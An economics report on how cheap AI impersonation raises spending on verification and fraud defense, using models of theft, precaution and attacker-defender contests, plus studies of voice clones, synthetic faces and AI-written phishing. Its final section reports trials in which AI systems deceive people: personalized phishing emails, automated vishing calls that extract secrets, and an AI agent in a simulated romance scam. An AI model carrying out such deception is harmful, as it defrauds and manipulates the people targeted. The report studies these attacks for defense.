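# How much cheap AI impersonation could raise spending on verification and defense

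## What counts as spending on verification and defense, and how impersonation affects it

AI impersonation means using artificial intelligence to pass as a particular real person, or as an invented person the target believes is real, through voice, video, text or documents. It has become cheap: a criminal with a smartphone app or free software can change their face during a live video call, according to *Criminals Increasing Use of Generative AI to Commit Fraud*, a notice from the CFTC, the US futures market regulator. Many everyday identity checks worked because this kind of impersonation was hard. As those checks become less useful, people and firms have to put work into other ones. Verification is the work of establishing that a person, message or document is what it claims to be. Defense spending includes verification and all the other resources people use to prevent, detect or limit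 fraud.

When a supplier's bookkeeper called to say that the firm had changed banks, the clerk who paid the company's suppliers used to recognize the voice and enter the new account number. Recognizing the voice is no longer enough, because AI can imitate it. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) advises people to hang up on such a call, look up the organization's number themselves and call it. If a company makes this a rule, the clerk spends ten minutes finding the number and calling, and someone at the supplier spends ten minutes answering. If nobody picks up, the payment waits until the next day, and perhaps a shipment does too. A manager also has to approve the change, and someone has to train the staff and keep the list of trusted numbers current. At $45 an hour for everyone's time, an invented but ordinary figure, the clerk's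 and supplier's twenty minutes alone cost $15. With twenty such changes a week, that comes to $15,600 a year, half of it paid by the suppliers.

No record of fraud will show any of this, because no fraud took place.

### Money that moves and work that disappears

When an impostor succeeds, the stolen money moves from the victim to the thief, which economists call a transfer. The labor, equipment and time spent on the theft, or on guarding against it, are a resource cost because they are used up and could have produced something else.

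The distinction goes back at least to the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who in his *Manual of Political Economy* (1906) divided human effort into producing or transforming goods and appropriating goods that others have produced. An hour spent forging invoices is appropriation. Pareto's division needs a small extension to cover the clerk, who spends her hour on the phone protecting existing wealth, without appropriating goods or adding to their supply.

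The legal scholar Richard Posner made that extension explicit in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1974), which used theft as an analogy for monopoly and built on Gordon Tullock's 1967 article on the welfare costs of both. Theft only transfers wealth, but its social cost is well above zero because the chance of a gain draws people and equipment into stealing and then into protection. Posner's footnotes add that a thief may also break something, and that stolen goods may be worth less to the thief than to the owner. These direct losses matter little for impersonation fraud, which mostly takes money, because a stolen dollar is worth close to a dollar to whoever holds it. Nearly all the economic cost therefore comes from the effort put into committing fraud and guarding against it.

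The resource cost of impersonation can be much larger than the transfer. In an invented example, an impostor spends $200 worth of time and equipment to take $1,000 from one firm, and a hundred firms each spend $50 on checks because they know such impostors exist. The transfer is $1,000, the only amount that crime statistics would show. The resource cost is $5,200, made up of the impostor's $200 and the firms' $5,000.

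Now suppose software cuts the cost of the impostor's effort to $20, and the firms respond by raising their spending on checks to $80 each. The theft is still $1,000, but the resource cost rises 54 percent to $8,020. If the new checks work perfectly, recorded losses drop to zero, but the firms still spend $8,000. Recorded losses can therefore fall while resource costs rise.

The impostor's $200 counts as a social cost only to the extent that the impostor would otherwise have done something useful with the time. If they would have been stealing in some other way, the economy has not lost much.

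### Four forms the cost can take

Purchased security, such as identity-checking services, fraud-screening software, consultants and guards, is the easiest spending to count because firms pay invoices for it. Fraud insurance looks similar on a company's books, but it is mostly a transfer among policyholders, because part of the premium goes to compensate victims. Only the insurer's costs of running the scheme use up resources.

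Staff time is harder to identify. The time that clerks spend on callbacks, managers on second approvals and staff on an afternoon of training is paid for through the wages of people who don't have "security" or "fraud" in their job titles, so a count of security workers would miss it.

Verification also takes customers' and suppliers' time. They photograph their identity cards, wait on hold, and wait again while a bank examines an ordinary payment. Honest people whom a check wrongly rejects lose the most time, because they have to prove their identity again. A company has little reason to consider this lost time when deciding how strict to make its checks, because it doesn't pay for it.

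Finally, some exchanges do not happen at all. Suppose a buyer values a piece of work at $500 and a new, unknown supplier could do it for $450, so the deal would create $50 of value. If establishing that the supplier is genuine costs $60, the deal is off. The loss to society is the forgone $50, not the full $500 value of the work or the $60, which nobody spent. As long as the two sides can share the cost of a check, the loss from an abandoned exchange is always smaller than that cost. The cost of a check is therefore a rough ceiling on the loss from each deal, but the number of lost deals is hard to establish because people rarely record business they did not do. Accounts of older kinds of crime have the same gap, since budgets for protection leave out the evenings people spend at home because they fear the streets.

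### How cheap impersonation leads to more checking

*The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of the mechanism. Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, accepts that fraud and forgery are old but argues that their economics have changed. Convincing fakes used to require someone who could edit video, imitate a voice or persuade a stranger, but prompts, templates and ready-made services can now do much of this. This change leads to higher defense spending through three channels.

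Cheaper impersonation can increase the number of fraud attempts. A fraud is worth trying when the chance of success multiplied by the take exceeds the cost of the attempt. If the take is $1,000, a $50 attempt has to work one time in 20 to break even, while a $1 attempt has to work only one time in 1,000. Lower costs therefore make it worth targeting people who were previously too wary or too poor, and bring in fraudsters who previously lacked the skill. Conversation used to limit the number of attempts because a person had to build rapport with each victim, but Ferrara points out that chatbots can now do that too. The FBI likewise describes criminals using AI to write messages faster and so reach more people.

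Attempts also become more convincing. AI tools remove the spelling mistakes and odd phrasing that once gave many frauds away, which matters most for criminals writing in a foreign language. Ferrara adds that a fraud can now copy a particular company's style and follow its internal procedures. In early 2024 Hong Kong police described a case in which an employee authorized large transfers after joining what seemed to be a confidential video meeting with senior colleagues. The fraudsters had put the meeting together from publicly available video and voice recordings. Impostors can also pose as the people a victim would turn to for help. A 2026 FBI notice describes scammers who pretend to be FBI staff handling complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The scammers, whose tools include AI-generated videos, target people whom other criminals have already defrauded.

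The remaining channel, probably the most important for spending, is the loss of easy ways to check who someone is. A familiar voice used to be excellent evidence because the real bookkeeper could produce it without effort and an impostor could hardly produce it at all. The same was true of a face on a screen, a plausible document or a fluent letter. Ferrara argues that institutions built their procedures around proofs that were informative because they were hard to fake. Once they are easy to fake, a clerk can learn very little from them, even when nobody is trying to fool her.

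Suppose that one in a thousand calls the clerk receives about new bank details comes from an impostor, that $50,000 is at stake each time, and that a callback costs $15. These figures are invented, and experiments would have to measure how well people and machines really detect impostors. If one impostor in a hundred can pass for the bookkeeper by ear, the company loses an average of 50 cents per call by trusting the voice, so a callback isn't worth its cost. If cloning software lets eighty in a hundred pass, the average loss rises to $40 and the callback is worth making, even though the number of impostors hasn't changed. Because the clerk can't tell which caller is the impostor, she has to call back all thousand, 999 of whom are honest. The cost of checking therefore grows with the volume of honest business, which is enormous, and only indirectly with the volume of crime.

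The same pattern appears with documents. Ferrara cites 2025 reporting on a measurable increase in AI-generated fake receipts in expense claims, realistic down to the wear on the paper. Companies have responded by replacing a reviewer's quick look with automated detection, metadata checks and comparison with other facts about the trip. These checks apply to every employee's receipts, including the real ones. Costs also rise when someone claims that genuine evidence could be fake, because the honest party then has to pay to prove it is real.

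Ferrara calls the total an "epistemic tax" on commerce and government, meaning the extra friction and expense of finding out what happened and who said what. The essay doesn't include an estimate of this tax. Its cases were chosen to illustrate different mechanisms, so they can't show how common any of them is. The essay does give good reason to expect a positive effect on spending, but that effect could be trivial or very large. Ferrara also proposes measuring "verification load", the resources and friction that authentication requires, including the burden on wrongly suspected people. This is close to the quantity this report is trying to estimate.

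### Where the cost appears in national accounts

Official statistics of output include only part of the spending on verification and defense, and they list it under other names. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts final goods and services but excludes what firms use up in producing them, which statisticians call intermediate consumption. For example, GDP includes flour that a household buys, but when a bakery buys flour to make bread, GDP counts only the bread.

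The same rule applies to security, so when a worker moves from baking bread to guarding, the effect on GDP depends on who buys the guarding. If a bakery buys it, GDP falls, because there is less bread and the guarding is an input. If households buy it to protect their homes, GDP stays roughly the same, because the guarding is a final service, even though the country has less bread and more guards in both cases.

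| What happens | Treatment in the accounts | GDP, if the same people are working |
|---|---|---|
| A firm subscribes to a fraud-screening service | Input to production | Lower |
| A firm's own staff call suppliers back | Ordinary payroll | Lower |
| A firm buys verification equipment that lasts for years | Investment | About the same at first |
| A household pays for identity monitoring | Household consumption | About the same |
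| A police force hires fraud investigators | Government consumption | About the same |
| A customer waits on hold in the evening | None | The same |
| A worthwhile deal falls through | None; the output is simply missing | Lower |

Equipment has its own row because intermediate consumption excludes fixed assets, according to *Intermediate Consumption (P.2)*, a text from an older edition of the European accounting rules. A scanner counts toward GDP in the year the firm buys it, and its cost shows up later as wear. Nobody can look up the total for the other business rows because, under the same text, the goods and services a firm uses for security are pooled with everything its main business consumes. The European Commission's rules class security services as an ancillary activity of a firm, along with cleaning, accounting and storage.

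In the national accounts, this spending shows up as lower productivity, since the firm employs more people and buys more services to sell the same amount. Edward Denison, an economist who studied the sources of growth, treated crime this way in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Survey of Current Business* (1979). He argued that rising crime had forced American businesses to divert resources to preventing it, while thefts of merchandise reduced measured output directly. He grouped crime with pollution controls and worker-safety rules, which also took labor and capital away from measured production. Together the three subtracted 0.04 percentage points a year from the growth of output per worker in 1948–73, and 0.44 points in 1973–76. Crime's share must be smaller, possibly much smaller. By the same reasoning, if AI impersonation is making companies spend heavily on checks, the national accounts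 will show somewhat disappointing productivity without showing the cause.

### The quantity to estimate

The number sought is the added resource cost of impersonation as a share of output, compared with a world that lacks cheap AI impersonation and is otherwise the same. Write D for all the resources that go into defense, in the four forms above, and A for those that attackers use. Y is annual output. With the subscript 1 for the actual world and 0 for the comparison world, the quantity is

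(D₁ + A₁ − D₀ − A₀) / Y

The result excludes stolen money. In an economy about the size of the United States, which produces $30 trillion a year, a result of 0.1 percent would mean $30 billion. The result is a cost expressed as a share of GDP, but only some of it would show up as a change in GDP, because D includes customers' free time and deals that never happened. The attackers' part could rise or fall, since each attempt costs less but there are more of them.

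Most of the difficulty is in estimating D₀. Firms were already increasing their security spending for reasons that have little to do with cloned voices, such as stolen passwords and malicious software, so a measure of AI's effect based on spending before and after AI impersonation tools arrived would include growth that would have happened anyway. AI also makes some checks cheaper. A bank may save money by using AI to read identity documents, but it could do the same in the comparison world, where every use of AI except cheap impersonation is still available. Those savings therefore belong in both D₁ and D₀.

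Whether an expense is one-time or recurring also matters, and the two can look much alike in the first year's budget. Ferrara recommends that institutions stop trusting things that look or sound authentic and start trusting authenticated procedures, such as confirming large transfers over a separate channel. Setting up such a system is largely a one-time expense, but calling back every supplier remains an expense for as long as the company has suppliers.

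## Economic theory of theft and precaution

How much an economy spends on defense depends on what thieves and their possible victims find worth doing. Economists began to model those choices formally only in the late 1960s, but John Stuart Mill had already lamented that so much of the world's talent goes into people "merely neutralizing one another" (quoted by Lasso de la Vega, Volij and Weinschelbaum). In these models, cheap AI impersonation corresponds to lower costs for the thief.

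### The effort behind a transfer

Gordon Tullock's interest in theft grew out of his study of monopoly. Two studies, from 1954 and 1960, measured the harm monopolies did by the sales that high prices prevented, and put the loss at only 0.07 and 0.01 percent of American national product. They left out the extra money customers paid, since it only moved from customers to firms. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalls his objection that a firm able to gain a monopoly worth $100 will pay up to $99 to get it. If it pays $99, its books will show a profit of only $1. The $99 worth of effort is a real loss that profit figures don't include.

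Tullock's 1967 article also covered theft, in which the thief and the victim both invest effort. A referee for the *American Economic Review* advised him to cut that part, but he kept it. Two more journals rejected the article before another accepted it and added "Theft" to the title.

The argument does not determine how large the effort is. Posner assumed that rivals for a monopoly together spend exactly what it is worth. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, illustrates this with ten rivals who each spend $10,000 on a one-in-ten chance of $100,000. If thieves behaved the same way, they would spend a dollar's worth of effort for every dollar they took, not counting what their victims spent. Tollison thinks it more realistic that rivals spend less than the prize, and notes that people with rare talents can keep part of it as profit. AI tools that let an unskilled impostor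 sound like a native speaker probably shrink that profit, which would bring fraud closer to Posner's case.

Tollison also objects to treating every lock as waste. He cites an estimate by Laband and Sophocleus that included locks, insurance, police and the military, and came to almost half of American national product in 1985. He argues that in a society where people steal, a lock makes property more productive, and is wasteful only if the same resources could feasibly be put to better use. This is a good objection to such totals, but it matters less for the added cost of cheap AI impersonation, because a world without it would also have thieves and locks.

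### Visible and hidden precautions

Even if everyone agrees on what to count, victims may spend too much or too little. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, studied this with a model of many identical households, many identical thieves and no police. Each household chooses a level of precaution x to minimize its own total cost,

p · s(x) + x

where p is the chance that a thief comes and s(x) is the amount the thief gets away with.

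Precautions can help in three ways. They can send the thief to a neighbor (diversion), reduce what the thief takes (theft reduction), or make stealing less rewarding in general, so thieves steal less (deterrence). Diversion works only if thieves can see the precaution from outside, like bars on a window. A household acting alone ignores deterrence, because its own safe doesn't change how much thieves steal overall.

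A hypothetical example shows how a precaution can be worthwhile for one firm but wasteful when every firm takes it. Each of many firms has a 10 percent chance per year of losing $1,000 to an impostor. For $40, a firm can buy a visible check that halves its own risk by sending impostors elsewhere. This reduces its expected loss by $50, so it buys the check. Once every firm has done so, impostors have no easier targets, and each firm's risk is, say, 9 percent. Every firm has then paid $40 to reduce its expected loss by $10.

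Suppose a hidden check costs $60 and recovers half of any stolen payment. A firm acting alone expects the check to save it 10 percent of $500, or $50, so it doesn't buy. If all firms bought the check, impostors would keep only $500 from each success, and some would quit. With the risk down to 4 percent, a firm's expected loss would fall from $100 to $20. That $80 saving exceeds the check's price, so the firms would gain by agreeing to buy it together.

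Society might still be worse off. Shavell doesn't count the stolen money as a social cost, so the only social benefit is the effort thieves save. Thieves keep stealing until the last theft costs them as much as it brings in, so the thefts that stopped must have cost them between $500 and $1,000 each. At an average of $750, the saving is $45 per firm, less than the $60 price of the check. If the risk fell to 1 percent instead, the saving would be about $68, enough to justify the check.

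Shavell proves more generally that households always buy fewer hidden precautions than they would if they chose jointly, but may buy more or fewer visible ones. Compared with what is best for society, thieves included, they may buy too much or too little of either kind. The common summary that people overbuy visible protection and underbuy hidden protection therefore describes only a tendency, which depends on how strongly thieves respond.

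Car theft allows a test, because the same device has been hidden in some countries and advertised in others. Lojack is a small radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car showed that it had Lojack, so thieves could not tell which cars to avoid. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply where Lojack was available, while other crimes hardly changed. They estimated that an additional unit in high-crime areas had benefited society by fifteen times its cost. The buyer received less than a tenth of the total benefit, so people bought far too few units.

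*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, reports that every three Lojack units installed in central cities prevented about one theft a year. Police recovered 95 percent of stolen cars that had Lojack, against roughly 60 percent of all stolen cars, and the average loss per theft was about $1,000 instead of $4,000. Boston's car theft rate fell by half after Lojack arrived, but that drop also reflects everything else that changed in the city.

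In Mexico, Ford put Lojack into certain new models in four states and its dealers publicized this, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. In *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) used insurers' theft reports from 1999 to 2004 to compare the risk before and after. Theft of the protected cars fell 48 percent, or about 119 cars a year. Thieves took about 22 more cars a year of the same models in states without the program, which offset 18 percent of the reduction. He found no clear increase for other models. Because thieves could tell which cars were protected, the program harmed some other owners instead of helping them, as Shavell's model allows, but most of the prevented thefts did not reappear elsewhere in his data.

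Shifting crime from one victim to another can also be useful. *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime* argues that the people crime hurts most tend to take the most precautions. If so, those precautions divert theft toward people it hurts less.

A company's callback rule resembles Lojack, the hidden car transmitter, since an impostor may not learn of the rule until the clerk hangs up to call back. The rule's value to other firms depends on impostors quitting, and cheap AI makes them less likely to quit. If widespread callbacks cut the success rate of a $1,000 fraud from 10 percent to 1 percent, an impostor who spends $50 per attempt gives up, but one who spends $1 carries on, and the firms have to keep calling back. Callbacks probably also divert fewer impostors to other firms, because an impostor who can afford to try every firm has no need to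 choose among them. A car thief can steal only so many cars in a night, so Lojack's large benefit to car owners without it may be a poor guide to how much callbacks against AI impersonation would protect other firms.

### A contest between attacker and defender

To see how defense spending responds when attack gets cheaper, suppose an attacker and a defender compete over something worth *V*. The attacker puts in *a* units of effort at *c* each, and the defender puts in *d* units at *k* each. The attack succeeds with probability *a*/(*a*+*d*), the attacker's share of total effort. Economists call this a Tullock contest.

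The attacker chooses a to maximize V·a/(a+d) − c·a. The defender chooses d to minimize V·a/(a+d) + k·d, the expected loss plus the cost of defense. Both add effort until one more unit brings in exactly what it costs, which gives two conditions:

V·d/(a+d)² = c  and  V·a/(a+d)² = k

Dividing the first by the second gives c·a = k·d, so the two sides spend the same amount of money. The chance of success is then k/(k+c), total effort is V/(c+k), and defense spending is

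k·d = V·ck/(c+k)²

The table holds the defender's unit cost at k = 1 and makes attack steadily cheaper. Its percentages are shares of V.

| Attacker's unit cost c | Chance of success (also the expected loss) | Defense spending | Defender's loss and spending together | Defense spending per dollar lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 9% | 19% | $0.90 |
| 4 | 20% | 16% | 36% | $0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 75% | $0.50 |
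| 0.25 | 80% | 16% | 96% | $0.20 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 8% | 99% | $0.09 |

As attacks get cheaper, defense spending rises until the two sides' costs are equal, then falls. It falls because the attacker can now outdo each unit of defense for less than it cost, so the defender gradually gives up. The defender's combined loss and spending still keep rising toward V. In practice, giving up would often mean abandoning the channel, for instance by refusing all changes of bank details by phone, and the harm would then be inconvenience and lost business.

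Halving the attacker's cost at most doubles defense spending, and the ninefold fall from 9 to 1 in the table raises it only 2.8 times. If both sides' costs fall in the same proportion, spending doesn't change. Each side gets more effort for its money, so there are more fake calls and more automated checks at the same total cost. The effect on spending therefore depends on whether AI helps impostors more than it helps the people checking them, and we can only find that out by measuring both costs. If impostors facing a serious defense still win much less than half the time, spending has room to rise.

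As the last column shows, the model's main weakness for this report is that defense spending divided by the expected loss, c/(c+k), is always below one. The attacker spends the same amount, so the resource cost is less than $2 for every dollar stolen. The model doesn't fit any crime with a higher measured social cost ratio.

In the contest model, defensive spending stays below remaining losses because the model assumes that success depends on each side's share of total effort. If a defender spends until the last dollar saves one dollar, the ratio of spending to remaining losses equals the percentage by which losses fall when defense rises by 1 percent. In the contest that figure is d/(a+d), where d is the defender's effort and a is the attacker's, so it can't reach one. With a very effective check, losses can fall by much more than 1 percent, and spending can then far exceed the losses that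 remain.

In the earlier example of the clerk's thousand calls, trusting cloned voices would cost the company an expected $40,000, and calling everyone back costs $15,000. If callbacks expose 99 impostors in 100, the remaining expected loss is $400, so the company rightly spends over 37 times what it still expects to lose. The contest model doesn't cover this case, because its one attacker always attacks its one defender. Adding many firms that nobody attacks wouldn't be enough to fix this, since each firm would spend less because its risk would be lower. The ratio is high here because each honest caller costs a fixed amount to check and the check stops nearly every fraud.

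The model also assumes that the victim loses exactly what the thief gains. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues, 2026), a paper on decoy computer systems, points out that an asset can be worth different amounts to the two sides. In fraud the victim's stake is often larger, because a theft can also bring investigations, missed payments and angry customers. If the thief stands to gain $1,000 and the victim to lose $3,000, with c and k both equal to 1, the same calculation gives a 25 percent chance of success and defense spending of about $560, more than twice the thief's expected take of $250. With equal stakes of $1,000, the victim would spend $250, half the thief's expected take of $500.

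### The 37 percent rule

Another approach is to hold attackers' behavior fixed and calculate how much a single firm should spend on security. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) considered a firm protecting a set of information, such as a customer list. An attack comes with probability t, succeeds with probability v if the firm does nothing, and then costs the firm λ. The expected loss without any investment is therefore v·t·λ. Spending on security lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, and the firm stops spending when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. For two broad classes of security technology, Gordon and Loeb showed that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss without investment, and in most cases is much lower.

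The 1/e figure is easy to derive when each additional dollar removes the same proportion, y, of the remaining loss. If X is the expected loss without investment, spending z reduces it to X·e^(−yz). The best choice is z = ln(yX)/y, provided yX is more than 1. As a share of X, this is ln(m)/m, where m = yX. This share peaks at 1/e, when m = e.

The 37 percent limit applies to X, the loss the firm would expect without the investment. If X is $1 million and m is 100, the best spending is about $46,000, or 4.6 percent of X, and the remaining expected loss is $10,000. Someone who saw only that remaining loss in the firm's records and applied the limit to it would conclude that the firm should spend no more than $3,700, when the best spending is 4.6 times the recorded loss. Recorded fraud losses therefore can't serve as a ceiling on sensible defense spending, because the defense is part of the reason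 they are low. Gordon and Loeb add that the investment may come on top of existing measures, in which case the relevant loss is the one the firm would suffer with only those measures in place.

The result assumes that the firm cares only about average losses, so it treats a small chance of ruin no more seriously than frequent small losses that average the same. It also assumes that there is one threat, that the firm can't make attacks less frequent, and that the possible loss isn't catastrophic. Finally, it assumes that even a small investment helps, that each further dollar helps less, and that no finite amount can make the information perfectly safe.

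The 37 percent limit does not hold for every technology that meets Gordon and Loeb's mathematical conditions, a question they had left open. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, credits the first counterexamples to Kjell Hausken, who had changed several of the assumptions, and then builds one that satisfies them all. He starts with a technology in which spending z multiplies the chance of a breach by (1 − z/b)ⁿ, where b is the price of complete safety. The optimal spending can then reach ((n−1)/n)ⁿ⁻¹ of the expected loss, which is 44 percent when n is 3 and approaches 50 percent as n falls toward 2. He then changes the curve slightly, so that safety is never quite complete, to make it fit the original conditions. If he also drops one smoothness requirement, n can fall toward 1 and the share approaches 100 percent.

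Callbacks are close to that extreme case. When n is near 1, each dollar removes almost the same amount of loss until none is left, much as each callback removes the expected loss from one call. If impostors could pass by voice 31 percent of the time, the clerk's company would lose an average of $15.50 per unchecked call. A perfectly reliable callback at $15 would still be worth making, even though it would cost 97 percent of the expected loss. For checks of this kind, the only firm limit is that a check shouldn't cost more than the loss it prevents.

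Gordon and Loeb also found that the best level of investment can rise and then fall as information becomes more vulnerable, because extremely vulnerable information may cost too much to protect. The contest model produces the same pattern, even though attackers respond to defense only in the contest model. A company whose clerks used to rely on recognizing voices may therefore do best to stop spending on voice recognition and verify identity in other ways.

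### When checking becomes the scarce input

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at a human level. According to the paper, computing power and accumulated knowledge quickly reduce the cost of automation, while verification depends on human time and experience, which are hard to expand. AI can then produce far more than people can check, so verification limits how much of its output is useful.

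Catalini and colleagues expect incomes to shift toward people who can verify AI's work or accept liability for it. They also expect firms to profit from using unchecked AI work, because part of any damage falls on others. The supply of capable checkers may shrink, since AI is taking over the junior jobs in which experts used to learn.

They are writing about companies that check the output of their own AI systems, but part of the argument carries over to fraud. A fake call costs almost nothing to make, while a callback takes two people's time. In the contest model, this means c falls while k stays near the level set by wages. The incentive to skip checks also applies to fraud. A company that lets customers open accounts with little proof of identity gains their business, while someone else may bear the cost when an impostor uses such an account to receive stolen money.

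The argument is weaker where the only question is who sent something. Judging whether an AI system has written a sound contract takes legal knowledge, but establishing that the contract came from a particular supplier requires only proof of origin. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A computer can check one in a fraction of a second, however well a forger imitates the supplier's style, so human attention doesn't limit how many a company can check. Catalini and colleagues say this kind of cryptographic proof will gain value. They also warn that an AI used to verify another AI may share its blind spots, but this concern applies to software that tries to recognize cloned voices and hardly at all to signatures.

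Digital signatures don't show whether a supplier is honest or whether a thief has stolen the key. People also lose keys, and companies deal with strangers who have never had one. Someone still has to verify each applicant's identity before issuing a key, and an impostor who can no longer fool the payments clerk has an incentive to target that check instead.

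## Tests of AI impersonation and of the checks against it

Researchers have measured the attacker's cost in the contest model fairly directly, by playing cloned voices to listeners, showing people synthetic faces and sending them deceptive messages. The defender's cost is harder to measure because it is spread across so many honest people.

### Cloned voices

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with a commercial service that cost as little as $5 a month. They played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener judged that both were the same person 83 percent of the time. The figure was 100 percent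 for two real clips of one person and 11 percent for two people with similar voices.

These numbers give a rough idea of how strong a familiar voice still is as evidence. A clerk would be about nine times as likely to think "It sounds like her" when the caller was the bookkeeper as when it was someone with a similar voice, but only 1.2 times as likely as when it was a clone. The earlier example, in which 80 of 100 cloned voices got past the clerk, is therefore plausible. A clerk who has talked to the bookkeeper for years might do better than these listeners, who heard strangers in clips averaging about five seconds.

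Knowing that a voice may be fake helps only a little. Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 people to say whether single clips were real or AI-generated. The listeners recognized 61 percent of the clones and mistook a third of the real voices for AI.

That second kind of mistake seems to be getting more common. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) repeated a 2021 listening game with 1,768 players and 138 voice systems. Players recognized 71.2 percent of the fakes, against 72.9 percent in 2021, but their accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7 to 64.1 percent. Recognition of fakes held steady partly because the game included older systems that were easier to detect, and players caught only 61 percent of fakes from commercial services. Players chose to take part and knew that many clips were fake, so they were probably more suspicious than people answering an ordinary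 call. But if even some of that suspicion carries over to ordinary calls, honest callers will spend more time proving who they are.

Scam calls may be even harder to judge. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, some recorded by people and some generated by AI, and did worse than chance at telling them apart. Many relied on hesitations and emotional tone, which current software can imitate.

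### Synthetic faces

Studies of faces disagree much more. Participants in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) were right 54 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found an average accuracy of 85 percent among 1,664 people.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of image generator. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on images from five generators. Before participants were trained, their accuracy on single photos ranged from about 57 percent for StyleGAN2, a 2020 system, to about 89 percent for Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 2024. Accuracy was about 78 percent for images made through GPT-5. The newer systems tended to produce an overly polished look, which untrained people noticed more easily than small flaws in skin or hair.

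Average accuracy understates the risk of fraud because an impostor can pick the generator that fools people best, discard any face that looks wrong, and choose whom to target. Kim and Kim found that accuracy among people using phones fell by 0.6 percentage points per year of age, or about 24 points over 40 years. The decline was less than half as steep among people using computers.

Training can help people spot AI-generated images, but it has to be specific to the generator. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, teaching people the flaws particular to GPT-5 images raised their accuracy on single images from 82 to 94 percent, and it had not declined significantly five months later. General training hardly helped with GPT-5 images, and for three of the five generators it made people reject more real photos. A company doesn't know which generator an impostor will use, and it would have to retrain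 employees as new ones appear. At the $45 an hour assumed earlier, each half-hour session costs about $22 per employee.

These tests used still pictures, so they don't show how well people would do in a live video meeting like the one in the Hong Kong case. Müller and Choong cite a meta-analysis of 56 studies, with 86,155 participants, that found an overall accuracy of 55.5 percent across sound, images, text and video.

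### What an attempt costs and how often it works

A person can fail to spot a fake and still refuse the request. Trials that record what people do are therefore more useful for estimating an impersonator's return on an attempt than trials that only test whether people can spot the fake.

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 volunteers who expected marketing messages. Most had been recruited around universities. Spear phishing means using a message tailored to the recipient to trick them into clicking a link or giving up information. Generic scam emails got 12 percent of recipients to click. Emails personalized by human experts got 54 percent to click, as did emails personalized by AI. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rates for experts and AI could easily differ by 20 points or more.

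The difference in cost was much clearer. An expert spent 30 minutes on each email, while the automated system needed one minute of human time and five cents in fees. At the global average wage the researchers used, $2.25 an hour, an expert's email cost $1.14 and the AI's cost 9 cents. At the US average they used, $34.55 an hour, the costs were $17.29 and 63 cents.

Heiding and colleagues also estimated profits, but those estimates are much weaker. They assumed that each successful fraud brings in $136 and that 0.6 to 7.9 percent of clicks lead to one, a range taken from legitimate online marketing. At their middle value of 2.35 percent, an AI-written email brings in an average of $1.72, which is more than it costs at either wage, while the expert's email is profitable only at the lower wage.

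AI did less well in a much larger trial. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested about 7,700 university staff as part of the university's security training. Generic emails got about 4 percent to click, AI-personalized ones 10 percent and hand-written personalized ones 24 percent. The staff had received a warning and training materials a week before the emails started. The researchers used small models that an attacker could run privately, so stronger models might do better. The staff with the most public information about them clicked least. When the models had more material to work from, they tended to paraphrase it and drift off topic.

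Even here, AI was far cheaper per click, so a less convincing email can still be more profitable. Each AI email cost about 3 cents, or 30 cents per click. Each hand-written email took about seven minutes, which comes to $1.12 per click at the lower of the two wages Heiding and colleagues used and $17 at the higher.

Phone calls cost slightly more. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), a study of phishing by voice, 240 people played a company secretary and took calls from an AI system without knowing it was not a person. In one of each person's three calls, the AI tried to get a secret, such as a password, and 52 percent of people gave it up. The share was 77 percent among those told only to be professional and 33 percent among those told that the company had already suffered such attacks. A call cost about 39 cents, so this warning, the strongest tested, raised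 the attacker's cost per secret from about 50 cents to $1.16.

The secrets were invented, so people may have guarded them less carefully than their own. The experiment also had no human callers for comparison. Still, 82 percent of participants said afterwards that they had recognized the AI at once or after a few exchanges, which means many of them must have given it the secret anyway. Recognizing an artificial voice doesn't protect people who see nothing wrong with an automated caller.

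AI may have an even larger advantage in frauds that take weeks of conversation. Romance scammers build affection before asking for money, and today's operations rely on workers, many of them trafficked or coerced, who each handle dozens of conversations. In a simulation reported in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants trusted an AI agent more than human operators, and complied with 46 percent of the agent's requests and 18 percent of the operators'.

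| Test | What counted as success | AI | Comparison | Cost per AI attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Clicking a link | 54% | Experts 54%, generic 12% | 5 cents plus a minute of work |
| Czybik and colleagues | Clicking a link | 10% | Hand-written 24%, generic 4% | 3 cents |
| *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* | Giving up an invented secret | 52% | None | 39 cents |
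| *Love, Lies, and Language Models* | Complying with a request | 46% | Human operators 18% | Not reported |

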